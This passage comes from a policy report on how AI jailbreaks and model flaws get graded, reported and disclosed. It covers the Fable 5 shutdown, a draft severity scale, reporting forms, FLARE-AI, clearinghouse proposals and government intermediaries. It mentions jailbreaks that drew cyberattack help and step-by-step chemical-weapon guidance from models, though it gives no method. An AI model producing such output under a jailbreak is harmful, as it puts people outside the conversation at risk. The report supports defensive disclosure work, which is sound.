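The episode sets an awkward precedent for people who find flaws. Amazon reported a jailbreak privately to the developer, as coordinated disclosure recommends, but the government learned of it almost immediately, before any repair, and a commercial product became unavailable worldwide. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can trigger enforcement. A developer might similarly discourage outside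 testing if a minor finding could lead to weeks of lost business. An agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity would reduce both dangers.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of such a method, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Graders add up scores on four criteria.

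| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks and targets it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
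| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

If capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Otherwise, the total score sets a provisional level that graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if a repair will take a long time.

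Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that a vast number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak could have reached level 4, because the flaw was new, critical and present in software everywhere. The same jailbreak today is at level 0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw and attackers gain nothing from the model finding it.

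The example works well because Log4Shell has been public, and fixable, for years. The reasoning is harder to accept when several models can find a flaw that nobody has yet repaired. Each developer could then rate a jailbreak of its own model at zero because the other models offer the same ability, and all of them would keep offering it. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a similar excuse for publishing dangerous research.

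Discoverability has a related problem, because under the draft a technique can score zero when a trusted finder is keeping it confidential. This offers little protection if others can easily find the same technique, and research cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggests they often can. The score should therefore depend mainly on how hard the technique is to rediscover.

### Can a developer grade its own model?

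The Amazon jailbreak would be at level 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. Anthropic's main defence in the dispute would therefore have settled the matter on the scale that the company itself proposed. The defence may still be right, and capability gain is an obvious thing to measure, but this is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to measure it.

Developers have advantages as graders because they can test many variants quickly, know what their filters should block, and can see whether customers have tried the same technique. But their interests can distort the grade. Anthropic had applied to sell shares to the public, and a high grade could have kept its best product offline for longer. It also had reason to stress how dangerous its models were when it restricted them, which Schneier called "a fantastic PR move". A company could gain from describing a model as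 exceptionally dangerous in April and a jailbreak of it as trivial in June, even if both descriptions were accurate.

The other parties were not neutral either. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the order.

Outsiders can check some of the four criteria more easily than others. Anyone with Amazon's prompts and the code it tested could repeat the comparison on other public models, so a developer's score for capability gain can be credible if the developer shares that material with an independent tester. Breadth is harder to verify, because a developer that finds no further uses for a jailbreak may not have searched for long. A low score for breadth therefore deserves less trust than a low score for capability gain. Anthropic's reporting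 programme could help, since outside researchers may find uses the company has missed.

The Atlantic Council article proposes that CAISI do the evaluation and that the export control agency restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. CAISI could also confirm or correct a developer's grade before either side acted on it. CAISI would have to work fast, and the article acknowledges that it is underfunded and has no confirmed director. Anthropic had 90 minutes on 12 June, too little time for anyone to test a jailbreak properly, so a developer's own grade would probably still be the only one available in the first hours.

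## Surveys of reporting channels and the intermediaries built to connect them

Amazon could report its jailbreak of Fable 5 directly to Anthropic, but most finders have to start with a web form or an e-mail address. Two surveys have examined what these channels request and what they accept. Several organisations have built or proposed intermediaries to connect the channels. Most of these intermediaries are too new to have a record, so for now they can be judged mainly by their designs.

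### Twelve systems and their forms

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four accept reports only about a single developer's products, and eight accept reports about any developer's. Three allow anonymous reports, nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. The reporting forms have between seven and 53 fields.

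| System | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
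| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Someone who finds a flaw affecting models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and who also wants to tell CERT/CC, has to fill in four forms. The forms have at least 30 required fields between them, and much of the information overlaps. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

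A long reporting form can still omit what a developer needs. Developers told the researchers they want to know the model, its version, how the finder reached it (such as through a website or another company's product) and where the finder is, because laws differ by location. Most systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although the answer determines how quickly everyone else has to act.

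The count of eight coordinating systems is generous because it records only that a process exists, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors. The team was building a tool to overcome fragmentation, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem. However, the numbers of fields are easy to check, and they support the claim that reporting is fragmented.

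### What AI companies accept

The figure of 36 per cent for AI companies without a disclosure channel comes from *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The researchers took 264 companies from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner and looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found none for 96 companies. Another 40 per cent ran a paid bug bounty, and 16 per cent took reports without paying. The remaining 21 companies offered only an e-mail address or similar contact. Model providers were the least likely to lack a channel, at 8 per cent, compared with 68 per cent of data science and machine-learning platforms.

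Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. In the study's final grouping, 46 companies explained how to report AI flaws, 115 had a reporting channel but did not mention AI, and 103 either had no channel or excluded AI flaws. A company may still act on a flaw that its policy does not mention. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had fixed prompt injection flaws.

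Companies that did mention AI were much readier to accept some kinds of flaw than others.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model's parameters or design) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

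The samples are small, and the 27 per cent acceptance rate for jailbreaks comes from just 11 policies. The pattern is still plausible. Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own trade secrets, and are more reluctant when the flaw is likely to harm someone else. Toxic content and false information made up 47 per cent of the publicly reported incidents that the study linked to these companies, although the news media probably over-report such cases. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and some have changed since.

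The most common reasons for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable effect on security or that the model was behaving as expected. Some companies also objected that they could not reproduce or patch such flaws. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete mitigation may be infeasible. Google's first point makes sense when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it makes little sense when the user obtains instructions for a weapon, because the victims are then outside the session.

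OpenAI (2025) also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on catalogue numbers. It assigns these numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers, and it sends jailbreak reports to separate channels. This matters little to customers of a hosted model, who have nothing to install. But it leaves other developers and researchers without a shared name for the flaw, and Boucher and Anderson found that recipients took a report more seriously when it had one.

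### Secrecy terms and self-grading

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing cannot know whether it is safe to publish.

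Google considers disclosure programmes unsuited to jailbreaks and prefers that users report problems through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute its reasons and tried the two tools it offers. One is a "thumbs-down" button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and users who click it get no acknowledgement. The other is a form for legal complaints, which warns that Google may take no action. Neither lets the finder describe the method behind a jailbreak. This is a serious gap even if fixes take as long as Google argues, because a developer can watch for a method that it cannot yet block.

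OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Finders must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's terms cover even resolved flaws unless the company consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Unlike an embargo, these terms have no end date, and they leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Bounties and coordination also conflicted in the "Trojan Source" case, but the restrictions there were less strict.

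Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules. This creates the same conflict of interest as in the dispute over Fable 5. An alternative was tried on a large scale once, at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Longpre and colleagues report that participants submitted statistical evidence of flaws and an independent panel settled disputes.

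The two critics are well informed, but both have a stake in the issue. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and SpaceXAI had apparently ignored Barton-Cooper's report. They suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports because a record that they knew of a risk could help someone sue them for negligence. That is plausible, but they give no case of a developer ignoring a report for this reason.

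After the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks with very different terms from its weapons programme.

| | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Weapons-related jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Accepted applicants |
| NDA | No | Yes |
| Publication | Allowed once the finder has coordinated the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent |
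| Telling other affected developers | Explicitly allowed | Not clearly allowed |
| Payment | No | Yes |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the order against Fable 5 had given Anthropic a strong incentive to show that it handled such reports well. Some of the difference also has a better justification, because an exploit loses much of its value once developers have patched the software, whereas instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the jailbreak that produced them stops working.

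That justifies keeping the model's answers, and perhaps complete prompts, secret permanently, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose much the same division. Under their proposal, finders could describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers before then. They also ask developers to publish their grading rules, allow appeals to an independent expert and accept reports all year.

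### One report through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is a free website where a finder writes one report for many recipients. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and four at coordination bodies. Their sample report describes the attack, covered in the earlier section on AI flaws, that recovered part of the design of OpenAI's models.

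The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and the finder can fill in up to 30.

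In the example, the finder names GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system, rates the severity as high, describes how to reproduce the attack and plans to publish within 30 days. In the eighth and last step, the website creates a file that both people and software can read, and suggests recipients based on the answers. The finder chooses among them or just downloads the file, and the website keeps no copy by default.

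The example records that the attack has caused harm, although the researchers had OpenAI's permission and later deleted what they copied. It lists OpenAI as the only developer among the planned recipients, whereas the real team warned every provider it knew to be vulnerable. The website can suggest the developers of the models a finder names, but someone has to test other models to find out whether they share the flaw. The connection to CERT/CC may therefore be more valuable than the automatic delivery.

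When FLARE-AI opened on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu and colleagues. CERT/CC's VINCE platform is one of the connected pathways, and Carnegie Mellon University credits its software engineer Greg Strom with building the connection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE and Hugging Face helped with the design. Several of the organisations consulted committed to connecting, but that does not mean they already receive reports. Finders still have to send the file themselves to recipients without a working connection.

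Because a model's answers vary by chance, a useful report should also give a success rate. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), a forerunner of FLARE-AI, recommended stating how often a bad output appears for relevant prompts. The developer and the finder can then compare that rate with test results after a repair. FLARE-AI makes this information optional, which keeps the form short but will leave some repairs hard to judge.

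Easier reporting could also make recipients' work harder. If 100 people each send a report to 12 organisations, the organisations will have 1,200 reports to sort between them, many about the same few flaws. Security researchers who tried early versions warned that near-identical jailbreaks could flood the system. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence, raised the same concern in an article on traeai and added that such schemes need credible organisations behind them. The article also describes a bill in Congress that would have the standards agency NIST maintain a central database of AI flaws.

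FLARE-AI's developers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They held user sessions and corrected the confusing terms and missing options these identified. Such sessions can show that a form is usable, but not that recipients will act on the reports.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

FLARE-AI passes reports on but does not check them or follow up on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent third party that would do both and have four functions.

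| Function | What the clearinghouse would do |
|---|---|
| Take in reports | Accept them all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are |
| Grade them | Apply one set of rules, written with input from all frontier developers, and have outside specialists check dangerous answers |
| Coordinate repair and disclosure | Tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share repairs |
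| Reward, credit and report | Pay finders from a fund supplied by developers, help them publish, and release statistics on jailbreaks and repair times for each model |

CERT/CC already does much of the third job, though in 2025 it notified some companies of a shared jailbreak a month later than others. The shared grading, the payments and the regular statistics would be new. The plan resembles the arrangement that did best in Kannan and Telang's model, a public intermediary that pays for flaws and warns everyone for free, but developers did not fund the intermediary in that model.

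Developers could avoid a lot of duplicated work by sharing repairs. A clearinghouse could hold a collection of jailbreak prompts on which several developers train their filters. Even a small collection might help, because in Peng and colleagues' experiments, one example from each family of jailbreak was enough for a useful first repair. However, anyone who stole the collection could use the prompts in attacks.

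A clearinghouse should know who submitted a report that contains weapons information, but checking identities may deter finders who fear legal action unless the clearinghouse keeps their names from developers. Testing for harmful answers often breaches a developer's terms of use, and many companies do not promise legal protection. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 67 per cent of policies that mentioned AI had some such protection, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

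The Fable 5 episode will make it harder to agree on telling governments at the same time as developers. A developer that would welcome a neutral body forwarding jailbreaks to it might object if that body also sent them to officials who can take its product offline within a day. Agreed severity grades would help if the officials accepted them.

### Sharing among developers and evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has already brokered a more limited agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave urge members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether members share jailbreaks every week or hardly ever.

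An agreement among developers can work quickly because engineers can compare attacks and repairs directly, but outside finders have no part in it. A jailbreak is shared only if a member receives it and decides to pass it on, and a member may hesitate to show a competitor where its product failed. Companies outside the forum get no warning, like non-subscribers to Kannan and Telang's subscription service.

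Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have offered advice for developers that run their own programmes for safeguard bypasses, their term for jailbreaks and similar attacks. The advice appeared in a joint blog post, the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises its main principles:

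- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success
- review the safeguards internally and deal with the first weaknesses before opening the programme
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers

The agencies supported such programmes but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. They also warned that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used, how public a programme should be, and how to handle attacks that work on several developers' models. An intermediary is meant to solve that last problem, so the advice mainly improves the single-developer channels that an intermediary would connect.

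Independent evaluators also find flaws, and they have begun to set their own terms for disclosing them. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy. Transluce's August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* meets this requirement by treating security vulnerabilities differently from behavioural flaws.

| | Security vulnerabilities | Behavioural flaws |
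|---|---|---|
| Examples | Data leaks, universal jailbreaks | Flattery, manipulation, hate speech |
| Advance notice to the developer | Normally | Case by case |
| Wait before publication | Generally no more than 60 days | No fixed period |
| Main consideration | Keeping the flaw from attackers until the developer can fix it | Whether secrecy helps or harms the public |

Behavioural flaws get different treatment because keeping them secret may protect nobody. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, there is no attacker to exploit the details, and people can choose a safer product once they know. Transluce, a non-profit, may also tell other developers whose models could have the same vulnerability, so its policy provides part of an intermediary's function without a central organisation.

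The line between the two categories depends partly on whether a specific and feasible repair exists. This follows the logic of Arora and colleagues' model, in which a deadline helps only if it can speed up a repair. But a developer would then have an incentive to call a jailbreak unfixable, because its critics would have to prove otherwise before the usual advance notice applied. Or the developer might prefer to have the notice and insist that a repair was coming.

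The policy also lets Transluce withhold some of its attack prompts and use them later to check whether the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the reported examples. There is a large exception for evaluators that need special access to a model. They may have to sign an NDA that overrides the usual terms, so a developer can make secrecy a condition of access.

### Governments as intermediaries

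The American clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July 2026. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had required the Treasury to create it within 30 days, in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director. The White House (2026) reported that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities from several industries. It also aims to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice.

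In August, CISA and the Treasury released Gold Eagle, a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and supports validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The tool addresses a real problem for maintainers, including those of PHP and curl. Experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

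Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software flaws, including those that AI finds. The order does not mention jailbreaks or other flaws in the behaviour of AI models. Gold Eagle's remit would cover a flaw in a program that runs language models, but probably not a prompt that gets weapons instructions from a chatbot, so it cannot replace the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

Participation in Gold Eagle, the White House's AI-backed initiative for coordinating work on software vulnerabilities, is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes a body that coordinates repairs but does not order them. When Gold Eagle opened, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run it day to day. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported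 clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concludes that its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find.

The European Union relies less on trust, since its Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a disclosure process and includes a reporting duty that was due to apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

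The duty covers products with digital elements. An application with a built-in model probably counts, while a chatbot that people use only through a website may not. It is also unclear whether regulators would treat a jailbreak as an exploited vulnerability. The EU's AI Act separately requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but those reports concern harm that has already happened.

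Critics object to giving governments unfixed flaws because an agency might use them for spying or fail to keep them secret. The United States has long had a covert procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated that the NSA held only dozens of undisclosed flaws, far fewer than his audience of hackers had guessed (Fortune, 2016). Even dozens can do great damage, as in 2017, when the WannaCry attack used an NSA tool that a group called the Shadow Brokers had published.

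The Cipher Brief lists other leaks of this kind, including purported CIA hacking techniques that WikiLeaks published and the theft of at least three undisclosed flaws from the Italian company Hacking Team. Marshall Erwin, then head of trust at Mozilla, told the publication that the earlier debate had focused on whether somebody else would discover a flaw independently. After these thefts, the government's own security became part of the debate.

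The objection is stronger against Gold Eagle than against the European duty. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a government hears about a flaw that at least one attacker is already using, so a leak would add attackers to an existing attack. Gold Eagle also takes in flaws that perhaps no attacker knows about. The order gives the NSA, which spies as well as defends, a consulting role and does not ban using reported flaws for intelligence. A published rule against such use would deprive the government of some opportunities but give companies a reason to take part.

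### Leaks, money, silence and open weights

These designs differ most in what they store and in what they can do when a developer fails to respond.

| Design | Position in late 2026 | Central store of unfixed flaws | Pressure on a silent developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Launched as a demonstration | No, by default | None of its own, though recipients such as CERT/CC can publish |
| Jailbreak clearinghouse | Proposal | Yes | Publication after the embargo, and statistics for each model |
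| Transluce's policy | In force | Only its own findings | Publication, generally within 60 days |
| Gold Eagle | Operating | Yes | None, because participation is voluntary |

Luta Security, Katie Moussouris's company, called Gold Eagle a potential "bug jackpot" for hackers, who could break into one organisation instead of a thousand. Suppose that 1,000 developers each hold one unfixed flaw, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in every year. On average, ten flaws leak a year. If a clearinghouse with the same risk also holds all 1,000 flaws, the average rises to about 20, because the developers still have their own copies. All 1,000 would leak together once in a hundred years on average. The real risk would probably be higher, since attackers would try much harder to break into the clearinghouse.

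FLARE-AI avoids this by storing nothing by default, but every recipient then holds a copy, and extra copies quickly raise the risk of a leak, as calculated in the section on theory. Longpre and colleagues recognise the danger of centralising reports. Their design would send full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases, which is staged disclosure by recipient. But a website that stores no reports cannot spot duplicates, chase a developer or publish repair times. A clearinghouse could reduce its own risk by deleting the prompts once the affected developers have them and keeping only the dates, grades and a short description, but it would then need the finder's help to test a repair.

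Funding can weaken an intermediary's independence in subtler ways. In the proposed clearinghouse, developers would pay the bounties and help write the grading rules, so a severe grade would cost them money and damage their reputations. A developer that disliked its statistics could threaten to leave. Fixing contributions for several years and keeping graders out of collecting them would weaken that threat. The Frontier Model Forum is even less independent, because it answers to the same companies that share their flaws through it. Public funding avoids dependence on developers but exposes an intermediary to political pressure, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed how quickly officials and a developer can come into conflict.

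None of these organisations can force a developer to repair a model. Publishing a working jailbreak would put pressure on an unresponsive company, but if the jailbreak were weapons-related, the public would bear the risk. Publishing statistics is safer. If a clearinghouse had reported that SpaceXAI had left a severe jailbreak unanswered for 60 days, customers and regulators would have gained useful information without attackers learning much. A dated record held by a third party would also remove any legal advantage in ignoring a report, since the developer could no longer claim it was never told.

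This pressure works only if someone with influence over the developer pays attention. Large customers might, and a regulator could require repairs by a deadline, though the right deadline would vary by flaw. Transluce may publish without warning the developer first, but only if the developer has a pattern of retaliating against researchers or lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection. This gives developers a reason to adopt fair policies, but if one does not, publishing without warning also puts its users at risk.

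Open-weight models are the hardest case for every design because an embargo gives developers time to make a repair that may never reach the copies people have downloaded. Transluce may withhold dangerous details about such models indefinitely. A clearinghouse could record when the developer published a corrected version, but that record would give little indication of how many people still ran the old one. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread from one model to others built on it.

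An intermediary can still reach the companies that host these models. Transluce may notify hosting platforms, and FLARE-AI's designers include Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face. A platform could put a warning on every model derived from a flawed one, whereas in the earlier case only the original had a warning. It could also stop offering the flawed version for download, but neither step would affect copies on private computers. For a weapons-related jailbreak of an open-weight model, the most useful people to warn privately may therefore be those who can act outside the model, such as suppliers of dangerous chemicals.
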